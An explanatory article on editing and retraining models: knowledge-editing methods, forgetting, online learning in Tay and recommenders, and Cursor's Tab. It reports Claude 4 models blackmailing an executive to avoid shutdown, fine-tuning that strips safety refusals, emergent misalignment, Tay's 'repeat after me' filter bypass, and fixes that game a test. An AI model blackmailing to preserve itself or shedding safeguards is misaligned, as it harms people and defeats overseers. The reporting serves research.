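A toy layer has one output, a score for how edible something is. The key for rocks is k1 = (1, 0) and the key for rock salt is k2 = (0.3, 0.954). Both have length one, and their similarity, the dot product k1·k2, is 0.3. With weights of (0.8, 0.5), rocks score 0.8 and rock salt scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.954 = 0.72.

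The developer wants rocks to score 0, which is a correction of −0.8. Many changes to the weights would achieve this. The smallest is

change in weights = correction × k1 ÷ (k1·k1)

or (−0.8, 0) in this case. The new weights are (0, 0.5), and rocks now score 0. But rock salt has fallen to 0.48, although nobody wanted to change it. The output for k2 always shifts by

correction × (k1·k2) ÷ (k1·k1)

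so keys of length one with a similarity of 0.3 pass on 30% of the correction. Here that is 0.24. A step of ordinary training on the rocks example has the same side effect, because the gradient also points along k1.

Some of this spill-over is useful, because without it the model would learn only one exact wording. A paraphrase whose key has a similarity of 0.9 receives 90% of the correction. But similarity inside the network may not match the scope of the correction. The question about gravel in a salad should get the full correction, but if its key had a similarity of 0.1, it would get only 10%. Rock salt would get 30%, although it should get none.

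A developer who knows about rock salt can protect it by removing the part of the change that affects k2. The change then becomes (−0.8, 0.25), which still takes rocks to 0 and leaves rock salt at 0.72, but is about 5% larger than the smallest change. If the two keys had a similarity of 0.95, it would have to be 3.2 times as large as the smallest change. A larger change can do more harm to the unprotected keys.

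Real language models have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so these percentages don't carry over exactly, but a similar rule seems to hold. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradients of related facts and finds that their similarity strongly indicates whether an edit to one will spread to the other. In the toy layer, gradient similarity is equivalent to key similarity. The paper also finds that even strong multilingual models can get an edited fact wrong when the question is in another language.

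### ROME and the editing of single facts

The best-known early editing method applies the toy calculation to a real model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. Then they added noise to the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, and restored the original states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately.

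They concluded that this part works roughly like the toy layer, with a key that stands for the subject and an output, or value, that carries what the model knows about it. Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, writes a new pair into one layer. It gets the key k\* by running the subject's name through the model after several random openings and averaging the results. It finds the value v\* by searching for an output that makes the model produce the new answer. It then replaces the weights W with

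new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

As before, v\* − Wk\* is the correction. C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. If ordinary text uses all directions equally and independently, C is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the one for the toy layer. Otherwise, C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that ordinary text uses little, which protects other facts on average without requiring a list of them.

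To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a good test because the model can't already have learned them. The researchers also checked whether the model still gave the original answer for neighbouring subjects, where that answer is right. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements, with a separate edit for each.

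| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in paraphrases | Neighbours keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the change protected most of those answers, but the model then often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME did well on both measures. After the edit about Curie, two other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, whereas ROME did not change his field. The scoring is lenient, however, because the model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have written something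 else.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts, and didn't intend it for large-scale use. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction only. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change its answer when asked to name Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes a separate edit. ROME also takes its key from the subject's name, so an edit about rocks would affect "gravel", "pebbles" and "a small stone" only to the extent that their keys are similar to the edited one.

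### What follows from an edited fact

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also lead the model to place it in France and say that visitors pay for tickets in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of such consequences. Prominent editing methods often failed it. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. A year later, the work on messy ripple effects found that edits typically succeeded over 90% of the time on the edited fact but less than 50% of the time on its consequences, even in the easiest part of the test.

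Newer editors are better at protecting other facts but not much better at updating what follows from the edited fact. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known people and things. AlphaEdit, an editor that restricts its changes to directions the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, kept every fact the test checked for preservation. Its accuracy was 21% on logical consequences and 48% on one kind of question that combines the edited fact with another. On a second kind of combined question, AlphaEdit and the two other editors in the comparison all scored 0%.

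An editor of this type changes what the model recalls when it meets a certain name. To answer the question about the salad, the model has to recall that gravel is rock and that rocks aren't food, then use both facts. The edit wasn't fitted to any of these steps. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) therefore trains models on stories that introduce a new fact and on questions that take several steps of reasoning with it. The stories helped with every dataset and training method tested. When the new facts arrived in five batches, accuracy on the earlier ones fell only modestly, and there was no loss of general knowledge on MMLU, a broad exam.

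### Thousands of edits in a row

A developer would have many mistakes to correct, and new ones keep turning up. Computing many edits together works fairly well, because one calculation can balance them against each other. Making them in sequence is harder, because each edit changes weights that the previous edits relied on. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the resulting breakdown to the strongest directions in the weight matrices, which general abilities depend on and repeated edits gradually distort.

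In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared making 10,000 edits one by one with computing them together. One by one, the edits of MEMIT, a successor to ROME from the same group, and of AlphaEdit stopped working after about 2,000, and the model lost its ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The same number of edits computed together did no such damage. Liu and colleagues then derived an update that handles edits one at a time but, for a single layer, gives exactly the same result as computing them all together. It keeps a running total of the keys of all earlier edits, so that each new edit takes them into account. They also proved that the drift in the weights stays below a fixed limit with this update, but can grow in proportion to the number of edits with an editor that ignores its earlier ones.

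This is how the new method did on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, using CounterFact's false statements:

| Edits so far | New answer given | Given for paraphrases | Other answers kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model still worked, but about half of the edits failed when the question was reworded. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the model gave the new answer to 84.5% of reworded questions after 10,000 edits, so the result depends heavily on which facts the developer wants to change. The alarming scores in the column for other answers mean little without the unedited model's score. For example, *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model, Mistral-7B, had a specificity of 50% after 20,000 ZsRE edits, compared with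 48% before any editing.

Ma and colleagues made their edits 100 at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit fell to zero on Mistral-7B, though AlphaEdit still scored 86% on a Llama model. The editors that kept working all rescale each new gradient using the average and spread of the gradients from earlier edits, which keeps any single edit from being far too large. Surprisingly, late edits worked better when the early ones had come first, because the editor then had a better estimate of what a normal gradient looks like. After half a million edits with Ma and colleagues' own version, StableEdit, the model still gave 74.5% of the new answers. Each edit takes a tenth of a second.

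Even here, answers to questions about the consequences of an edit improved less than answers about the edit itself. In one test with about 20,000 edits, StableEdit raised the share of correct answers to the edited questions from 39% to 79%. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, it reached 37%, compared with 30% for a version without the rescaling, which left the model's other scores practically where they had been before editing.

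### Twenty invented facts

Editors like these are specialised tools, and developers normally change a model by training it further. Further training raises the problem of catastrophic forgetting, a much larger version of the spill-over in the toy layer. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two, and it forgot the first set. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of that experiment.

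They invented facts that no model could know, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", and trained Qwen3-4B on twenty of them. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They used two main ways of writing a fact. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with common knowledge.

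The test questions did not appear in the training. Some asked only for the fact. Others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. It wouldn't, because the cold would melt it. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact but didn't answer the question. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model could state the fact but not use it.

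Right after training on a single fact, that gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Eight times as much repetition didn't help with the harder questions, but varied examples did, even when all 24 only restated the fact in different ways and never applied it. A developer who trained a model repeatedly on "rocks are not food" would probably get one that recites the sentence but still has trouble with the salad example.

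After training the model on all twenty facts, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, it answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%, respectively.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a teacher copy of the model has the fact in its prompt and the model learns to give the same answers without it. With prompts from the varied examples, the model retained 13% of the earlier facts when it trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, and 27% or 31%, depending on the variant, when it trained on its own attempts. Nothing they tried reliably kept half of the earlier facts usable.

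One remedy, based on the toy layer, is to make each adapter change the weights in directions that earlier adapters don't use. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by penalizing overlap. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The overlap was below 1% even before the penalty, so the direct interference between adapters seen in the toy example can't explain much of the forgetting here.

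Another experiment came closer to identifying the cause. The researchers wrote one fact into the model's weights, then ten more, and varied the method for the first fact separately from the method for the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly after the ten later facts were written.

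| How they wrote the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the researchers wrote the later facts mattered, but the care they took over the original fact made no clear difference. If this holds for larger models, a developer can't protect a correction by writing it well, because the next careless round of training can still make it unusable.

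The wrong answers suggest why. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, 69% of its answers gave material from a fact it had learned later. Asked about Zorvathine, it might describe the last invention in the sequence. Training a model repeatedly on one sentence apparently teaches it to produce that sentence for almost any question of the same kind.

The older facts hadn't vanished, though. Learning a fact raises the probability the model assigns to a plain statement of it. Even for facts for which the model got every question wrong, a median of 69% of this rise remained after the model had learned the twentieth fact (the match with the previous figure is a coincidence). O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a loss of access, not erasure, but they acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, since they didn't show that anyone could retrieve the facts.

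Putting a fact in the prompt worked much better than training on it. The original model got 91% of the questions right with the fact in the prompt, but this was under lenient grading, so it isn't comparable with the trained model's 46% under strict grading. A fairer comparison uses only the model that had already learned all twenty facts from varied examples, and only the questions that required it to use them. Under strict grading, that model got about 46% right from its weights alone and 77% when the fact was also in the prompt.

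The training also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81% to 62%. A model changed with Liu and colleagues' editor lost only two points on MMLU after 10,000 edits, but that model was larger and the test was different. The edits also often failed when the question was reworded.

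Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. The models are small, and most of the facts contradict what the models had already learned. Such facts are harder to learn than ones that are only new. Training on repeated examples also changed the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, so the advantage of varied examples may come partly from the smaller change. Companies train on far more data at once, and mixing old material with new, which they usually do, reduces forgetting.

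### Lost access in other kinds of training

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that knowledge a model seems to have forgotten can survive. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 imaginary people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they began teaching it facts about another 20,000 people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

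Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% when the retraining came after all the new training. Retraining could not have helped with people it left out if their biographies had gone from the weights, so the model had kept the biographies but lost the ability to answer questions from them. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training preserved more of this ability, raising accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Other methods that used no old data reached at most 22%.

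Safety training can disappear in the same way. Zheng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Qi and others on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", it refused none of them. Ten examples of refusals then brought its safety score back to about 99%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so it must have kept that knowledge even when it stopped refusing.

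Those ten examples were an attack, but customers who fine-tune a model for honest purposes can also weaken its safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary, harmless instruction data also made chat models refuse less often, though the effect was much smaller. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, even harmless ones, therefore has reason to repeat the safety tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

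Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the task in the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security holes into a program without telling the user. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave malicious answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

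A control experiment used the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. The malicious answers disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause them. The more likely explanation is that secretly sabotaging a user fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it made that whole character more probable. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model damaged in this way, which is consistent with how quickly Zheng and colleagues recovered refusals.

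A developer who trains a model on corrections can't assume that it will learn only what the developer intended. Training on "rocks are not food" could change a model's character, even though nobody editing a fact would expect it to. In a similar way, OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality caused references to goblins to spread across its models.

### Training on the test and teaching the reasons

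A correction to behaviour can also fail in the opposite way, by not spreading far enough. This happened when Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, the model works for a company and reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic tried and what each attempt achieved.

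They think the cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting on its own with tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model apparently relied on what it had learned from documents, including science fiction about scheming machines. In one scenario, the AI misbehaved more when it had a name other than Claude.

The obvious fix was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

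| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the ethical reasons for it | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test barely helped, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped a great deal. In the last row's examples, a user faces the ethical problem and the model only gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled it.

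The more important difference was in a separate automated audit of many kinds of bad conduct. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of fix is risky because it improves the score without removing much of the underlying problem, which the test can then no longer detect.

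The same data also shows that a good topic isn't enough. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. It is plausible that training on reasons generalises more widely than training on actions, and this would resemble what O'Neill and colleagues found about varied examples of a fact. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. In the example of eating rocks, the equivalent would be to train the model on how stones damage teeth and intestines instead of on more refusals to recommend eating them.

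They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, none of them written specifically for the test. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a related method, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to vanish once the model had been trained to reason, and in realistic tests of chats and agents, models trained on the two kinds of document did not differ substantially. The companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results don't contradict each other, but it remains unclear when such documents help.

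Finding a fix for a known failure is becoming routine. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, and for each one it found training that improved scores on public benchmarks without reducing the model's abilities. Claude was trying to improve those same benchmarks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the fixes carry over to other situations. Failure to carry over is the weakness Kutasov and colleagues found in training on cases like the test.

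Despite the success with advice and stories, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside the models and now puts much of its effort into finding the causes of specific bad behaviour, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

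## Microsoft's Tay and ByteDance's recommender, which learned while in use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo correct their models' weights one release at a time. Online learning removes the wait for the next release, but it lets users change the system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is usually cited as the warning against online learning, although there is little public evidence that Tay learned its worst output from users. Recommenders, which choose the videos, posts or ads a person sees, have learned during use for years, some with hundreds of millions of users.

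### Tay's 16 hours

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from its conversations. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes Microsoft researcher Kati London, who said before the launch, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

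Users of the message board 4chan began trying to provoke Tay the same day. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the events from tweets and 4chan threads, dates the first thread to 11 a.m. and finds that it had little effect for almost six hours. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions for this on 4chan.

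The command got around Tay's filters. BuzzFeed News reproduces an exchange in which a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment, so the user dictated one. People also abused a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

Tay signed off just after midnight. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) counted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and kept Tay offline. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. Fortune (2016) reports that Tay then tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, until it stopped and its account went private.

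Microsoft's explanation changed over those first days. The company first described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't identify, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for the attack.

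### How much Tay learned

Repeating dictated text requires no learning. A chatbot with fixed weights and the same repeat command would have posted the same insults, and Microsoft could have corrected it by deleting the command. An abusive phrase that Tay learned from users and later used with someone else would be evidence of learning.

*Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attributed the abuse almost entirely to dictation after a review of tens of thousands of tweets, though the sample it published was small and not random. *Exploring Possibility Space* at first said that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back later. Its author, who had no access to Tay's code, withdrew the claim the same day because he couldn't find an example.

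The opposite account is at least as widespread. According to a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, the dictated phrases skewed Tay's dataset until the chatbot used such language unprompted. IEEE Spectrum gives the same account, with one example. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

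Nobody had dictated that sentence to Tay, but Tay didn't necessarily learn it on Twitter. The public data from before the launch would have contained plenty of text about Hitler and totalitarianism, and a crude language system could have combined it wrongly without any influence from 4chan users. The Verge also found that, within the same 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. One would expect such contradictions from a system that imitates many people's writing, whether it collected the writing that day or months earlier.

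Microsoft could settle whether learning made Tay worse by asking the version it launched and the version it switched off the same harmless questions, if it kept both. Its apology offered no such comparison. The documented failures are therefore a command that Microsoft should have removed or restricted and filters that didn't cover it. Learning may have made things worse, but Tay is much weaker evidence about online learning than its reputation suggests.

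Hostile users can corrupt a chatbot that learns while in use. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose bot began making racist remarks a day or two after he activated it. He used the logs to trace the problem to one particularly vitriolic person. He let the bot go on learning, and some months later it made such remarks less often but hadn't stopped. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the fact that one person can supply a large share of what a small bot learns from.

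Microsoft designed its next chatbot, Zo, to shut down conversations about politics and religion, and to leave the chat if a user kept pressing. This would have blocked many harmless questions too.

### From a click to a changed weight

A recommender predicts how likely a person is to click, watch or buy each item it could show, and puts the most promising items first. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps training such a model while it serves users. The Next Platform connects the Monolith system with ByteDance's platforms in general, including TikTok, but the only product the paper names is BytePlus Recommend, a service for other businesses.

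Most of the model consists of very large tables in which each user, video or other item has its own row of numbers, called an embedding. Engineers call these numbers the sparse parameters because each prediction uses only the relevant rows. The dense parameters are ordinary network weights that combine those rows into a prediction, and every prediction uses all of them.

Suppose the model shows Ana a video:

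1. The software logs the features behind the prediction, meaning what the model had as input about Ana and the video.
2. Ana's click arrives in a separate log. A program called a joiner matches it to the first record by a key unique to that request. Some actions come days late, such as a purchase, so the joiner keeps older records on disk.
3. The matched record becomes a training example whose right answer is known, 1 for a click and 0 for none.
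4. A training machine runs the forward and backward passes on it and changes the weights, including the rows for Ana and the video.
5. At intervals of about a minute, the system copies the rows that have changed to the serving machines, which keep answering requests in the meantime. It copies the dense parameters once a day, when traffic is low.

Step 3 needs a correction because the training data makes clicks look too common. People ignore most of what they see, so the system discards many of the non-clicks to give clicks a larger share of the data. If 1% of showings lead to a click, there are 99 non-clicks for every click. Keeping a tenth of the non-clicks leaves 9.9 for every click, so the model learns to predict a 9.2% chance of a click. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.1 when the model is in use restores them to 1 to 99.

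Step 5 makes frequent updates practical. A full model takes up several terabytes, and the serving machines would need room for two copies to replace it while running. But few rows change in any one minute. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 changed rows of 1,024 numbers each, which come to about 400 megabytes. They also saw no conspicuous loss from serving a day-old copy of the dense parameters, because these change so slowly.

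Separate rows also prevent much of the spill-over that occurs when people edit language models. Training on a click for one video doesn't change another video's row, although it slightly changes the dense weights both videos share. Some systems save memory by making different IDs share rows. In the *Monolith* experiments on a public set of film ratings, accuracy fell when sharing reduced the number of distinct user rows by 7.7% and film rows by 2.9%.

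Ana's row also gives her private weights. Its 1,024 numbers take up four kilobytes, whereas a personal adapter for a large language model could take up most of a gigabyte.

### What faster updates are worth

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit on a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in order, with the model predicting each slice of data before training on it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is 50% for random guessing.

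| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Most of the gain came from updating every five hours rather than going two days without an update. Cutting the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. The paper concludes that the interval should be as short as possible, but this experiment didn't test the minute-level updates that ByteDance uses. The trend suggests they would add little on this data.

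In a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, the gain was far larger. Online training improved AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1% compared with batch training, which works through stored data. The paper doesn't give either model's AUC or the age of the batch-trained model. A 16% improvement on the 79.4% in the table would give about 92%, so the live baseline was probably much weaker or the percentages measure something else. The test supports online training for that model but doesn't show how much another company would gain.

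The same team found that losing some of what the model had learned hardly reduced its quality. The team saves the training machines' parameters once a day. With 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. In a service with 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day of feedback from 15,000 of them.

### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

It is still normal for recommenders to train while in use. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes industrial recommenders in general as training step by step on a stream of interactions, and *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the usual practice as batch training followed by streaming. The documentation for *Phoenix*, which ranks posts on the social network X, states that the production model trains continuously on real-time data. X published a frozen checkpoint from that process, so outsiders can study the model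 only as it was at one point in its training.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, copies the parameters of one recommender to its serving system in real time, according to *PIT* (2026). *TAGR* (2026) describes another recommender, used for advertising in live streams in a system with more than 400 million daily users. It trains continually, and its parameters are copied to the serving system periodically. One part of the training steers the model towards items that a second network scores highly for engagement and commercial value. This part runs only intermittently, to keep the model's preferences stable.

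Other companies also keep some of the weights fixed. The system in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) trains in full once a day. During the day it updates only the tables and freezes the dense parameters in one component to keep that component's output from drifting. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) explains that production systems group updates and send only the changes because copying a whole model can take minutes.

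Some recommenders manage with daily training. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a model that predicts clicks. When its engineers left the weights fixed, its advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. This happened even though they kept users' histories up to date, so fresh input didn't fully make up for old weights. They now fine-tune the model every day on the latest three days of data.

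*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) compares the effects of old weights and old summaries of users' behaviour. Using a six-month-old checkpoint reduced the model's gain by 3.40 points, while using five-day-old summaries reduced it by 0.38. The paper concludes that regular retraining matters much more than fresh summaries, but the two periods are very different. If both losses grew steadily, the gain would fall by about 0.08 points for each day the summaries aged and about 0.02 for each day the weights aged.

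### Why rankings tolerate it better than free text

ByteDance's recommender was trained to predict whether a user would click, and a click is a quick, unambiguous test of that prediction. Tay's conversations provided no comparable signal. Users might reply to an insult whether they enjoyed it or objected to it, and neither kind of reply contained the sentence Tay should have written. Developers can ask users for ratings, but OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up buttons in GPT-4o shows how easily a model learns to please users.

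The range of possible output also matters. A recommender chooses among existing items, which the company can check or remove separately from the model, while a chatbot can produce a sentence that nobody has reviewed. Most bad rankings do little harm because the user scrolls past a dull video, though a recommender that promotes a dangerous video to a million people does serious damage. With Tay, a screenshot of one tweet could embarrass Microsoft around the world.

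Forgetting also does less harm in a recommender than in a language model. Liu and colleagues argue that language barely changes over centuries, while a person's interests can shift within a minute. They exaggerate how stable language is, because a language model's facts do go out of date. Still, most of what it has learned about grammar or chemistry is worth keeping, while most of what a recommender has learned about last month's popular videos is not. Monolith even deletes the rows for users and items that have been inactive for long enough.

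People can still corrupt a recommender with fake clicks, but the effect depends on how much genuine data there is. For example, a system might rank videos only by the share of showings that lead to a click, and fake accounts might view a video 1,000 times and click every time. If the video already had 50,000 clicks from a million real showings, its rate would rise from 5.0% to 5.1%. If it were new, with 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, its rate would rise from 5% to 52.5%. New and obscure items are therefore easier to manipulate, as rarely asked questions were in Google's search results.

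Frequent updates would spread this manipulation within minutes, but they would also help to undo it. If the system showed the new video to 100,000 real people and 5% clicked, its click rate would fall to 5.9%. A chatbot that has learned an insult gets no such automatic correction from later users.

### Learning from its own choices

That correction depends on the system showing the item, but a recommender chooses which items to show and gets no clicks on the rest. Suppose people click on each of two videos 10% of the time, and the system shows each one ten times before favouring the one with more clicks. There is a 35% chance that the second video gets no clicks in its ten showings. If the first gets at least one, the system will keep showing it, and the second video's estimated click rate will stay at zero because nobody sees it again. Even a better video, with a true rate of 15%, would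 get no clicks in ten showings about one time in five.

More frequent training doesn't remove this error, since the new data comes from the same choices. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing users some items whose appeal the system can't yet predict well. Users then see some worse recommendations, but the system gets data on those items.

The more serious objection is that recommendations change what people do, and the system then learns from the changed behaviour as if it reflected their own taste. In a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt, training a recommender on the choices of users who had already been following recommendations made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. The study shows that this loop can do harm, but it doesn't measure the harm on any actual platform, where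 people may react differently from simulated users.

The measurements in *Monolith* can't show whether the objection is right. The seven days of ad clicks were a fixed record, so the model's predictions couldn't affect what users did next. In the live test the model could influence users, but AUC measures only how well it predicted their clicks. If a recommender narrowed people's interests until they clicked on the same few things every day, their clicks would be easier to predict and its AUC would rise.

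## Cursor's coding models, retrained on users' reactions every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has retrained two of its models several times a day using programmers' reactions to their suggestions. When a model proposes a change to a program, the programmer keeps it, deletes it or complains. A code editor can collect these reactions about as quickly as a recommender collects clicks.

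### Tab and the value of showing nothing

The smaller model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after each keystroke or cursor movement. If it is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. They aimed to reduce unwanted suggestions because these distract people.

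A filter is one way to do this. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had a small separate model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language, and that Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab's own weights.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

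0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

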